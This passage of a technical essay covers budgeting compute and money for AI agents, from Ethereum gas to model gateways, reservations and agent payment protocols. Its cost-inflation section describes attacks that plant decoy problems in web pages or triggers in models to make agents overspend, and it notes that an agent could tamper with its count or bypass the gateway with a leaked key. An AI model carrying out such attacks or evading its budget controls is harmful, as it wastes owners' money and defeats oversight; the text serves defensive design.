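For example, a contract with 1,000,000 gas left can forward up to 984,375, ignoring the small cost of the call itself. If the called contract uses all of it without finishing, the network undoes everything that contract did but does not refund the gas. The call returns a failure, and the caller continues with its remaining 15,625 gas. If the caller runs out too, the network undoes the caller's changes as well, and the user still pays for the gas.

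The 15,625 gas is enough for some simple steps. But storing a new value permanently has cost at least 20,000 gas for most of Ethereum's history, so the caller couldn't record that the call had failed. A contract that doesn't trust the one it is calling should forward less than the maximum.

The rule also limits how deeply contracts can call one another. Each level has at most 63/64 of the gas of the one above, so a chain that starts with 1,000,000 gas has at most about 207,000 left after 100 levels and 8,900 after 300. Before the rule, a contract could forward all its gas, and the only limit was a fixed maximum of 1,024 nested calls. An attacker could nest about a thousand calls before calling the victim, whose own calls would then exceed the maximum and fail. Now an attacker's gas nearly always runs out long before the chain gets that deep.

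A called contract can use up only the gas it receives, but a caller can do harm by forwarding too little. Some contracts carry out requests that other people have signed, and whoever submits the request chooses the gas. The submitter can choose an amount that makes the inner call fail but still lets the outer contract finish and mark the request as done. To prevent this, the outer contract has to check that enough gas is left before it makes the call.

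Nobody can add gas to a transaction that is already running. KeyKOS and seL4 can leave a program stopped while a keeper or a handler decides what to do, but Ethereum's thousands of computers can't wait for someone's decision about one contract. Ethereum can always undo unfinished work because contracts change only the shared record, and the network can discard those changes. A seL4 handler can't count on being able to undo the work of a server that operates a motor.

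Gas limits how much work a transaction can do but doesn't guarantee when the work happens, the same problem the video player had with a KeyKOS meter. Whoever assembles the next batch of transactions decides which to include, so a user in a hurry has to offer a higher price.

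## Setting a compute budget for AI agents

Ethereum can limit a computation before it starts because every instruction has a fixed price in gas. Providers, the companies that sell access to AI models, charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long, so nobody knows exactly what a call will cost until the model has finished its answer. An agent may make hundreds of calls on one task, and it may start other agents, called subagents, that make calls of their own.

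*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a case from late 2025 in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days. The team running them had set no limit and discovered the loop from a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Khan searched for failures, so the collection can't show how common they are.

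A grantor who wants to limit how much compute agents use has to decide what unit to count in, where to keep the count, how to divide the budget among agents, and what happens when the budget runs out.

### Choosing a unit

Tokens are a convenient unit for a single model, because the provider normally reports how many each call used, but they compare models poorly because prices per token differ. *OverThink* (2025), a paper on attacks that make models more expensive to run, gives prices of $1.50 per million output tokens for GPT-3.5 and $270 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If an agent can choose between these models, a budget of a million output tokens could cost either amount.

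A budget set in dollars can cover several models and paid tools, such as web searches, in one count. Somebody has to keep the price list up to date, or the count will stop matching the bill.

An organisation that runs models on its own GPUs may prefer to count GPU time. Like the processor time on a KeyKOS meter, unused GPU time can't be saved for later. If an agent keeps a GPU to itself while it waits for a slow tool, the budget should count the waiting time, because nobody else can use the GPU during that time.

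Steps are the easiest thing to count, but a step limit doesn't control cost very well. Agents usually resend the whole conversation with every call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that takes *n* steps sends 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens in all. This is 650,000 tokens after 25 steps and 2.55 million after 50, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input.

Khan tested this with an agent stuck in a retry loop and a cap of $0.0054. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, can limit the number of steps or turns. With only those limits, spending reached as much as 1,395 percent of the cap. The frameworks' developers didn't design step limits to control spending, but Khan included them because users rely on them for that. A step limit is still useful as a second control, because it can stop a loop of cheap calls long before the dollar budget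 runs out.

### Keeping the count out of the agent's reach

An agent that counts its own usage can get it wrong, and an agent that can run commands on its own computer may be able to change the count. It is safer to keep the count in a model gateway, a service that forwards each request from agents to AI models and records its cost. The gateway holds the provider's secret key. Each agent receives a different key that works only at the gateway, and the gateway can refuse requests made with it.

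KeyKOS separated permission to use processor time from permission to add more, and a gateway needs the same separation. The open-source gateway LiteLLM has a master key, which an administrator uses to create ordinary keys and set their budgets. An agent that obtained the master key could raise its own limit.

The agent must also have no other way to reach the models. If it can read a file containing a provider's key, it can bypass the gateway and its count. A limit set with the provider is a useful second barrier because it covers all requests billed to the account, including those that never passed through the gateway.

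Gateways can also lose track of spending. According to LiteLLM's documentation page *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway needs a database to enforce budgets. Without one, it logs a warning at startup and then serves requests past the global limit. With a database, LiteLLM still keeps the running total in Redis, an in-memory store. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total can drop, and a key can then exceed its budget until LiteLLM corrects the total.

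Meters in KeyKOS could also return to an earlier reading after a crash, but the programs' work returned to the same moment. A provider still charges for calls that are missing from the gateway's records. LiteLLM has a setting, off by default, that checks the total against the database and rejects requests when it can't verify the spending.

Batch requests can get past the check entirely. Each one names a file of prompts, so LiteLLM can't estimate the cost when the agent submits it, and records the cost only when the job finishes. A grantor who wants a firm limit should probably not let agents submit batches.

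### Dividing the budget among subagents

Budgets can form a tree, as space banks do. Suppose an organisation allows a team $500 a month, the team allows an agent $10 for a task, and the agent allows each of three subagents $4. If the gateway checks every call against the subagent's budget and all those above it, the subagents can't spend more than $10 together. Their limits add up to $12, so each can be sure of only the $2 that remains if the other two spend $4 each.

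LiteLLM supports part of such a tree. A team's keys all draw on the team's budget, and each key can have a smaller limit of its own. But the levels are fixed, and include teams, team members, keys, agents and sessions. A subagent that starts its own subagents may have to share its key with them. Their total use then stays within the key's limit, but any one of them can use all of it.

If a key belongs to a team, LiteLLM enforces the team's budget but not the personal budget of the key's owner, so someone with a personal limit of $50 could spend more through a team. Version 1.94.0 enforced both limits, but version 1.95.0 went back to enforcing only the team's.

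LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes limits for a single session, which is closer to a budget for one task. The caller attaches a session identifier to each request, and the gateway adds up the cost of requests with the same identifier. Subagents share the limit only if they use the same identifier. If an agent with a $5 session limit started 20 subagents and each used a new identifier, the 21 sessions could spend $105 before the session limits stopped them. A budget on the agent's key or team would still apply. The session counters also expire after an hour by default, so a long task may get a fresh allowance partway through.

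A program can check before any work starts that the subagents' budgets fit within their parent's. In an example from *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026), the coordinating agent has 300 seconds, 5 retries and 3 handoffs to other agents. Its researcher, coder and tester have allowances totaling 210 seconds, 5 retries and 2 handoffs. The plan passes the check, but it leaves no retries for the coordinator or for a fourth agent.

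The check prevents overcommitment, but an agent can still exceed its allowance once it is running. Ye and Tan tested a similar rule on 50 research topics, with three agents working one after another on each. The combined budgets never exceeded the total, but in one trial an agent used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget before the monitor stopped it. The monitor checked the count only between actions, and a single call can use thousands of tokens.

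### Fifty agents and ten dollars

Suppose 50 agents share a budget with $10 left, and each is about to make a call that will cost $0.80. The gateway checks each request against the amount already spent. If all 50 requests arrive before any call has finished, the gateway finds $10 available every time and forwards them all, and the calls cost $40.

The gateway can prevent this by reserving each call's maximum cost before it forwards the request. A call can't cost more than

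input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

The gateway can count or estimate the input from the request, which can also set the maximum output. If a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 100,000 input tokens and an output limit of 20,000 costs at most $0.50 + $0.50 = $1. If the answer is 12,000 tokens long, the request costs $0.80.

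| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 50 requests arrive: 10 admitted, 40 refused | $0 | $10.00 | $0 |
| The 10 calls finish and the gateway releases $2 | $8.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| 2 refused agents try again | $8.00 | $2.00 | $0 |
| The 2 calls finish | $9.60 | $0 | $0.40 |

After 12 calls have cost $9.60, the remaining $0.40 is too little for another reservation. The gateway has to check the balance and deduct the reservation in a single step, or two requests could reserve the same money. KeyKOS likewise deducted processor time before a process could use it.

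Khan reproduced the error with real calls. Three subagents shared a cap of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each call cost 23 units. Without a lock on the counter, all three passed the check before any had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs. When each subagent had to reserve 31 units first, none of the 30 runs went over the cap. Khan had made the model's answers nearly deterministic, so 30 runs are little better evidence than a few, but the cause is clear from the arithmetic.

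The cap would have covered two calls, but the version with reservations admitted only one because two reservations totaled 62 units. When Khan divided the cap strictly, giving each subagent 20 units, none could reserve enough for a call. At a cap of 100 units, strict division admitted all three.

Strict division is safe without a lock because the subagents share nothing. Khan's library for the Rust programming language makes the compiler reject a program that copies a budget or uses it again after splitting it. This protects against a programmer who forgets the lock, but for an agent working alone, a four-line Python counter did just as well.

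Reserving the maximum leaves some money unused while calls are running. The library's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average and 2.5 times in the median call. Asking the provider to count the input tokens first brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. In a live test with a $0.05 cap, the library accepted 22 of 40 tasks and stopped at $0.0404.

Gateways differ in whether they reserve a call's cost in advance. LiteLLM reserves the estimated maximum by default and replaces it with the actual cost afterwards. It overspent in all 30 of Khan's test runs, but those used a mode that checks spending after each call. LiteLLM can't reserve anything for some image and audio models because it has no price per token for them. According to a comment in the source code of liter-llm, a different program, its "hard" limit counts a call only after the response,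 so concurrent requests can together exceed it.

Another gateway, Hadrian, reserves an estimated cost, which is $0.10 by default. With that default, the 50 agents would have reserved $5 in total, so the gateway would have admitted all of them and they would still have spent $40. A reservation prevents overspending only if it is at least as large as the actual cost.

### Calls that never answer

Sometimes the gateway reserves money for a call and no answer comes back. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how returning the money after a wait lets agents spend it twice.

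Suppose a coordinator has a budget for two paid calls and gives one each to agents A and B. B makes its call. A's request reaches the provider, which completes it, but the network loses the reply. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back its allowance and gives it to B, which makes another call. The agents have now made three paid calls on a budget for two, although the coordinator never had more than two allocated at once.

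Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is proof of whether the call took place. The gateway can ask the provider. If the call took place, the gateway records the cost. If the provider can show that it didn't, and that the old request can no longer take effect, the money becomes available again. If nobody can ever find out, the budget loses the money for good. In their accounts, the amounts available, in transit between agents, reserved, uncertain, spent and written off must always add up to the amount issued.

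The same caution applies when agents lose contact with one another. Zhu and Wang prove that if two groups of agents can't communicate, letting both spend the same remaining dollar risks exceeding the limit. Each group needs its own share beforehand, which is a return to strict division.

The limit held when a model checker, a program that explores possible sequences of events, checked the design, and when two processes were crashed at chosen moments. The tests were small and didn't include any hosted AI model. The proofs also assume that every paid request passes through the gateway and that the provider can give a reliable account of what it did.

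If money stays reserved while the final charge is uncertain, a busy gateway can fill up with unsettled reservations. LiteLLM suggests turning reservation off temporarily if this makes the gateway refuse requests it should accept, but warns that concurrent requests may then exceed the budget. An administrator under pressure to get agents working again may well turn it off.

### Inputs that inflate the cost of reasoning

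Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning as output. According to *OverThink*, reasoning models can use more than seven times as many tokens as other models on the same task. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models may write long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3.

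*OverThink* describes an attack that uses up an agent's budget faster by giving the model extra problems to solve. The attacker puts these decoys into public material that the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, and the model works on them as well as on its task. At $270 per million output tokens, an answer that needs 2,000 tokens costs $0.54. If the decoys push it up to a limit of 20,000 tokens, it costs $5.40, and the same budget covers roughly a tenth as many calls.

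The survey lists other methods, some of which plant a trigger in the model so that a particular phrase sets off needless reasoning. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an input that makes a model keep writing words such as "Wait" and "But" at the ends of sentences, so that its reasoning doesn't finish. The input is an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model, so someone who can only put text on a web page normally couldn't supply one.

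A budget limits the damage from such attacks but doesn't prevent them. The owner loses no more than the budget, but the attacker can still use it up and keep the agent from finishing its work. If 50 agents share one budget, a single malicious web page read by one of them can stop the others. Giving each agent its own smaller limit within the shared budget reduces this risk.

Reservations protect the budget only if the output limit covers reasoning. Khan warns that for some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o-series, the provider charges for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't restrict, so a gateway would reserve too little. For these models, Khan advises using the provider's separate reasoning settings as the main control and the budget as a second one. The first estimates of how much to reserve for reasoning were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

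### Limits that stop requests and limits that only warn

A "limit" can notify the owner or block the agent's requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while requests continue, from hard limits, which make requests fail. The customer has to turn on the hard limit.

OpenAI's spending controls have changed. According to its settings page in May 2024, OpenAI would reject requests once a project passed its monthly cap, as Willison reported in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an apparently later description under which requests continued and the budget only triggered alerts. A cap set under the first rule would not have stopped spending under the second.

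Other providers also refuse requests at the limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes monthly limits for an organisation and limits for a workspace, a division of the organisation's account. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily, weekly or monthly limits for individual developers.

Gateways leave more decisions to the administrator. With agentgateway's *Per-key dollar or token budgets*, administrators can either reject requests over the limit or only record them. LiteLLM also has a soft budget for teams, which sends an email without blocking requests.

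| Control | At the limit | Do subagents share it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | warns | yes, within the same project or organisation |
| OpenAI hard limit | refuses requests, after a short delay | yes, within the same project or organisation |
| Anthropic spend limit | refuses requests | yes, within the same workspace or organisation |
| Anthropic apps gateway limit | refuses the next request after the developer passes the cap | yes, if they run under the same developer |
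| Mistral workspace limit | refuses requests | yes, within the same workspace |
| LiteLLM soft budget | warns | yes, within the same team |
| LiteLLM maximum budget | refuses requests, with the cost reserved first | yes, if their keys belong to the same team |
| LiteLLM session limit | refuses requests after the session passes the limit | only if they use the same session identifier |
| agentgateway key budget | refuses or only records, as configured | only if they use the same key |
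| Step limits in agent frameworks | end the agent's loop | no joint budget in dollars |

The last row is based on Ye and Tan's comparison of eight frameworks, which draws on their documentation. All eight can limit an agent's steps and running time, and all have at least partial limits on tokens. None has a budget in dollars or a rule that keeps subagents' budgets within their parent's. Developers using these frameworks therefore also need a gateway or a provider's limit.

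OpenAI warns that it doesn't enforce hard limits instantly, so spending can slightly exceed them. The excess is presumably larger when many agents make calls at once.

The length of the budget period also matters, because a group of agents can use up a monthly allowance in an afternoon. LiteLLM lets an administrator set budgets for several periods on one key, such as $10 a day and $100 a month. The daily count resets at midnight UTC, so an agent could spend $10 just before midnight and $10 just after. A KeyKOS program could likewise use two allowances back to back if its keeper refilled its meter at the start of each minute.

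### How well agents work within a budget

Ye and Tan ran an experiment in which one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for changes. The agents did each problem twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. In the version with a budget, their instructions included the amount they had left.

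| | With limits | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The limits cut token use by 90 percent. Agents with the limits solved five fewer of the 70 problems, a difference that Ye and Tan call not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). With only 70 problems, the experiment can't rule out that the limits made the agents somewhat worse.

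The token budget probably accounted for little of the saving, since even the agents without one used fewer than 50,000 tokens on average. Much of the saving may have come from the lower limit on rounds, or from telling the agents how much they had left. The experiment changed all three at once, so it can't separate their effects. Without limits, token use also varied enormously between problems, which suggests that a few very long runs accounted for much of the total.

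In another of their experiments, a model solved 70 percent of 50 logic puzzles with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86 percent with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning. A tight budget can therefore reduce quality, and the grantor has to find out by how much for the given task.

A larger budget doesn't always help. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that web-search agents didn't do better when researchers only let them make more tool calls, but improved when a small added component showed them how much of the budget remained. A more elaborate version adjusted the agent's plan, and how thoroughly it checked its answers, to fit the remaining budget.

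Telling an agent its budget doesn't enforce the limit. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight token budget stated in their instructions. An agent should know its balance so that it can plan, but the gateway should still refuse any request that exceeds that balance.

### Suspending an agent or ending it

When a budget reaches zero, the grantor can end the agent for good or suspend it until someone adds more. In Ye and Tan's system, an agent that exceeds its budget enters a final state called "violated", and the system releases its resources and records what happened. This is simple and makes it clear who used what, but an agent that was nearly finished loses whatever it hadn't saved.

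A KeyKOS process whose meter ran out paused until a keeper added time. An AI agent can do nearly the same if it is refused more compute between calls to the model. An agent is usually an ordinary program that sends the model the whole conversation with each call, so the model doesn't need to remember anything while the agent waits. If the program has saved the conversation and its files, it can resend the refused request after someone raises the limit, and continue.

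An agent's program has to be written to resume after reaching a limit, whereas a KeyKOS process needed no such preparation. When OpenAI or Anthropic refuses a request, the program receives an error. It may save its work and wait, or it may crash or report that the task has failed. When someone raises the limit, the provider accepts requests again but doesn't restart a program that has stopped. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's software for building agents on what happens when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns: "We don't have anything amazing here right now." LangGraph handles this better because it can save an agent's state at checkpoints and resume from there.

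A gateway could copy KeyKOS more closely by holding the request instead of refusing it, then forwarding it once a person or another program had topped up the budget. The requesting program would just get a slow reply. But most programs stop waiting after a few minutes. If the program had already given up and retried, the gateway would have to discard the first request or pay for an answer that nobody would read.

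An agent can't be suspended in the middle of a model call. Ye and Tan point out that providers don't offer a way to stop a model partway and keep what it has written within a guaranteed limit. A maximum output length does stop the model, but it may cut off a half-written program, and finishing the program takes another call that resends all the input.

Subagents make suspension harder. A parent agent may decide that a suspended subagent has failed and start a replacement. When the budget returns, both subagents may do the same work. The outside world also changes while an agent is stopped. For example, a login may expire, or a colleague may edit the file the agent was working on. A KeyKOS process that depended on anything outside the machine had the same problem.

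When a budget runs out, someone has to decide whether to add money. If that is another AI agent, its own budget can't draw on the empty one. The same is true of a KeyKOS keeper's meter. The grantor can also hold back a small amount, say $0.50 of a $10 budget, for a last call in which the agent writes down what it has done and what remains. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected costs.

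An agent may be able to keep running after it has spent its dollar budget. LiteLLM skips budget checks for models whose price an administrator has set to zero, so the agent can continue with a free model on the organisation's own hardware. That could be a good way to finish a summary, but if the budget is meant to limit how much the agent does, the grantor needs a separate limit on steps or GPU time for those models.

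## Giving AI agents money to spend

A compute budget covers an agent's calls to AI models, but many tasks also involve buying something from a stranger, such as a train ticket or a dataset. The seller has no reason to trust the buyer's gateway, so it needs to know that the payment is valid, while the buyer needs to know that the agent can't spend more than it was given.

### Mints and purses

*Capability-based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) shows how to build money out of capabilities. Its code is in E, a programming language in which one object can use another only if it holds a reference to it, so every reference is a capability. The paper's main example is an option to buy shares, carried out among five parties who don't trust one another.

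The underlying money system is much simpler. *The Need for Capability Policies* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) reprints its code, which takes 20 lines. A mint is an object that creates purses of one currency. Each purse has a balance, and the main things its holder can do are create an empty purse of the same currency and deposit money from another purse into this one.

Each purse also has a private function that lowers its balance. The purse hands this function out only inside a sealed box, which only purses from the same mint can open. When a purse receives a request to deposit $25 from another purse, it does the following:

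1. It asks the other purse for its sealed box.
2. It opens the box. If the other purse came from a different mint, this fails and the deposit stops.
3. It calls the function inside to take $25 from the other purse. If that purse holds less than $25, the function refuses and the deposit stops.
4. It adds $25 to its own balance.

Suppose an agent has a purse of $100 and wants to buy a report for $25 from a shop whose purse is empty.

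| Step | Agent's purse | Payment purse | Shop's purse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | | $0 | $100 |
| The agent creates an empty purse | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| It deposits $25 from its own purse into the new one | $75 | $25 | $0 | $100 |
| It sends the shop a capability to the new purse | $75 | $25 | $0 | $100 |
| The shop deposits the $25 into its own purse | $75 | $0 | $25 | $100 |

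The total stays at $100 because a deposit takes from one purse exactly what it adds to another, and only the mint can create a purse with money already in it. During a deposit the total is briefly $75, but E finishes one request before it starts the next, so no other object can act on the lower figure. The total of a currency therefore equals the amount the mint has issued, however many purses there are and whoever holds them.

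Before handing over the report, the shop should deposit the $25 in a purse that only the shop can reach. Until then, the agent could take the money back if it kept a copy of the capability to the payment purse.

The shop has to trust only its own purse, not the agent or the payment purse. An imitation purse can report any balance, but it has no box of its own that the shop's purse can open. If it passes on a box from a genuine purse, the $25 comes out of that purse, and the shop is still paid in real money.

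Drossopoulou and Noble found it easy to argue for conservation by reading the code, but they had no complete logic for proving formally that nobody can change the total without the mint, because the claim is about every program that might ever use a purse. They also warn that the rule is easy to break. In a second version, written in a restricted form of Java, each purse keeps a reference to its mint, and an apparently harmless function that returned this reference would let anyone with a purse create money.

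That version also accepts negative amounts. A deposit of minus $25 moves $25 the other way, out of the purse that should have received it. The total doesn't change, but if a shop lets customers supply the amount, they could take money already in the shop's purse. The E version rejects negative amounts.

Money can also disappear. The mint has no operation for withdrawing currency, so if someone destroys a purse with $25 in it, the total falls by $25. Drossopoulou and Noble avoid this by assuming that nobody destroys a purse. A designer who kept purses in storage from a space bank couldn't assume that, because whoever destroyed the bank would destroy the money too.

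Programmers can still use the design. Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint* documents a version for Goblins, a capability-based programming library, that adds an operation returning a purse's balance.

A purse sets a firm limit on how much an AI agent can spend. An agent with a purse of $100 can divide it among its subagents, but each dollar it gives away leaves its own purse, so it can't allocate more than $100 in total. A purse doesn't limit what the agent buys or from whom. To restrict payments to one shop, the grantor can keep the purse and give the agent a capability to an intermediate object that pays only that shop.

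### Prices for processor time and storage

Programs that can hold money can also buy computing resources from one another. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed organising large computer systems this way, with prices combining the local decisions of many parties. A KeyKOS meter counts seconds the same way whether the computer is busy or quiet. In a market, an urgent program can pay more, and a less urgent one can wait until the price falls.

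In an auction for processor time, a program has to be running to raise its bid. If it offers 10 cents for a turn and the price never drops below 12, it never runs, so it can't discover that its bid is too low. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, solve this by raising bids automatically. In their auction house, bids ride escalators that rise at different speeds. A program places its bid on one of them and sleeps while the bid climbs. At each turn, the auction house runs the program with the highest bid and charges it the second-highest amount. Since a winner doesn't pay its own bid, it has no reason to guess what others will offer.

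If the price of a turn is steady at 20 cents and a program's escalator raises its bid by 2 cents a turn, a bid that starts at zero wins after about ten turns. A program that keeps bidding this way gets about a tenth of the processor. A faster escalator gets it a larger share. When prices fluctuate, the program also pays a higher average price with a faster escalator, because slower bids tend to win when the price is low.

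The auction house also sets a maximum for opening bids. Suppose the maximum is 50 cents and the fastest escalator rises by 2 cents a turn. After 25 turns, a bid that started there at zero has reached 50 cents, and no newcomer can get ahead of it. Only a finite number of bids are still higher, so the program eventually runs. This proves that no program on the fastest escalator waits forever.

The proof assumes that the program can pay. If its account can't cover the bid when its turn comes, the auction house replaces the bid with a fixed bid equal to whatever is left in the account. A program with 10 cents left could then wait indefinitely.

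Shapiro's remark about starvation, in Schnabel's thread, concerned market-style schedulers that people had built. He doesn't name them, so we can't tell whether any used rising bids. Drexler and Miller offered their algorithm as a starting point for others to improve and reported no measurements. Their proof and Shapiro's remark can both be right, but for someone choosing a scheduler now, how working systems have behaved should count for more than the proof.

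Shapiro also points out that markets don't deal with priority inheritance, in which a program that holds up a more important one temporarily gets the higher priority. Drexler and Miller address a related problem with expense accounts. A client sends access to its account with each request, and the service draws on that account for the processor time it needs. The client can limit what it pays by sending a new account with a fixed sum in it. It can also send a shadow account, which passes charges to the real one and keeps a total.

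Expense accounts charge the right party, but as in seL4, a client whose allowance runs out partway through a request can still delay the others.

Drexler and Miller would charge for storage as well. Owners of memory act as landlords and set the rent by auction, and a program that can't pay loses its space, whereas Mungi left an overdrawn user's data alone. Eviction can also remove unused objects that companies would otherwise keep. Suppose three objects, each on a different company's machine, refer only to each other, and nobody uses them. Each looks useful to the company that stores it, because another object refers to it. But none of them has any income to pay rent, so they all eventually run out of money and their space is freed.

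The hard part is sharing the rent for an object that several programs want to keep. If three programs split a rent of $30 equally, each pays $10. But two of them could reach the object through a go-between that counts as one client, which would cut their shares to $7.50 each and raise the third program's to $15. Drexler and Miller therefore propose treating a client's contribution as an investment, repaid from a surcharge on each use of the object. That requires an estimate of future use, and clients can gain by giving false estimates.

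A decade later, researchers at Dartmouth College applied similar ideas to programs that travelled from one machine to another. *Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1998) describes a system with electronic cash, a bank and managers that controlled which resources the visiting programs used.

### The fractal reserve bank

Unlike a purse, which contains money, a KeyKOS meter contains a claim on the meter above it. Such claims can be overcommitted, meaning that they can add up to more than the meter above holds. The Fractal Reserve Bank, which Miller and his colleagues built for Joule, took overcommitment from meters. A patent on the idea has since expired.

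The choice between purses and claims affects how much money a grantor has to set aside. Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, each of which might need up to $40 but usually spends about $15. With purses, it has to put in $2,000 at the start. With claims, it could keep $1,000 in one account and let each agent draw up to $40. The agents would usually spend about $750 in total, and could never spend more than $1,000. If every agent needed its full $40, only the first 25 would get it.

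A seller can't treat such a claim as payment, because an agent with $40 left in its allowance may belong to an organisation whose account is empty. The seller has to draw the money from the account at the top before delivering anything, just as the shop had to empty the payment purse into its own. Claims are therefore convenient for dividing a budget inside an organisation, but paying outsiders requires money that nobody else can spend first.

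### How agents pay in late 2026

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number. The number itself does little to limit spending, since any shop that receives it could charge it again, and a malicious web page might get the agent to reveal it. The bank that issued the card enforces the credit limit. Some banks and card companies issue virtual cards, which are separate numbers with their own limits, and some work at only one shop.

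In April 2025, the card networks Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for payments by agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. In both, the agent receives a token, a substitute for the card number that the network ties to that agent, so a stolen token is worth much less than a stolen card number. The cardholder can set conditions on the agent's spending, and the network and the issuing bank can refuse a payment that breaks them. The token or the conditions can fix the payee by naming a shop. The purpose is harder to fix, because a bank normally sees the shop and the total but not the items bought.

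Mastercard also worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a specification for recording what the user authorised. According to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol blog, Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT by June 2026.

Existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a website they trust. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses purchases made by an agent instead. According to its documentation, the open questions are how a merchant can know that the user authorised the purchase and that the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

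AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements, so anyone can detect a change to them. Its specification describes two linked kinds. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment. Both come with receipts, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. An earlier version had three mandates, for the user's intentions, the contents of the cart and the payment.

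Suppose a user wants a train ticket for less than $80, but none is available before she goes to bed. She approves open mandates, which set out what the agent may buy and on what terms. When the agent finds a ticket for $72, the mandates become closed, so they now refer to that ticket and price. The other parties to the sale check the mandates before the payment goes through. If the user is present, she can approve the final purchase herself.

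AP2 can restrict spending to a particular purpose, which a purse can't, because the Checkout Mandate describes the goods. It can also fix the payee if the user's terms name one. How well the terms work depends on how precise they are. A merchant's software can check "a ticket to Leeds on Friday morning for under $80", but "a reasonable hotel" leaves the decision to the agent.

AP2 does not move money itself, as the payments company Eco explains. A card, bank transfer or digital currency settles the payment, so the limit holds only if the parties that check the mandates refuse purchases that break the terms. A signed permission to spend $80 also differs from a purse holding $80 because it does not change when it is used, whereas an $80 purchase empties the purse, and every copy of the purse's capability leads to that same empty purse. If the agent presented copies of the permission to two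 shops at once, each might find nothing wrong, so a party that sees both payments has to track the total spent.

The protocol is still changing. Version 0.2.0 came out in April 2026, according to Eco. In May, the Universal Commerce Protocol blog reports, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it had received AP2 and Verifiable Intent as contributions, so other companies may have a say in the next version.

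**x402.** The x402 protocol lets a program pay for something on the web during an ordinary request. It takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web set aside in the 1990s and which sites hardly used. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token that is meant to keep the value of one dollar and that moves between accounts on a blockchain. A typical payment works like this:

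1. The agent requests a page or a service.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of ways to pay. Each entry in x402's documentation gives an amount, an asset, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent's software picks an option it supports and signs an authorisation for that payment.
4. It repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server has a service called a facilitator check the authorisation, and then delivers what the agent asked for.
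6. The facilitator sends the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves the money.

An example in the documentation of Fireblocks, a digital asset custody company, has an amount of 10,000 units of USD Coin and a time limit of 300 seconds. A million units is one dollar, so the price is one cent. Card payments normally carry a fixed fee of several cents or more, so a sale this small is impractical by card.

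The agent's software either holds the key to a wallet or can use a service that signs with the key. Cloudflare points out in its documentation that the software doesn't need to trust the facilitator, which never holds the money. According to x402's *Exact Scheme*, the signature covers the payee's address, so the facilitator can't send the payment anywhere else.

This protects the payment after the agent has signed it, but the server supplies the payment address. If a fraudulent site asks for $20 and the agent signs, the protocol delivers the $20 to the fraudster. x402 has no field for what the user wanted and no budget for a task, so the limit is the wallet's balance. A grantor who wants a list of approved payees or a limit on each payment has to put the wallet's key behind a signing service that checks each request, much as a model gateway keeps the provider's key away from the agents.

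With the "exact" scheme, the agent pays a fixed sum. With "upto", it authorises a maximum, and the server charges for what the agent used. Polygon, a blockchain network, recommends "upto" for selling answers from AI models, whose cost nobody knows in advance. An agent might authorise $0.50 and pay $0.31. It has to trust the seller's report of how much it used, but it can't lose more than $0.50 on the call. Each authorisation works only once and expires if unused.

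An authorisation doesn't set money aside. Suppose 50 agents share a wallet with $10 in it, and each authorises a payment of up to $1. Each authorisation may pass the check, because the wallet has $10 at that moment. If the sellers all deliver and then charge $0.80, the first 12 collect $9.60 and the other 38 can't collect in full. In the earlier example of 50 agents behind a gateway, the organisation that owned the budget bore the cost of the error. With the shared wallet, the owner loses at most $10 and the sellers bear the rest.

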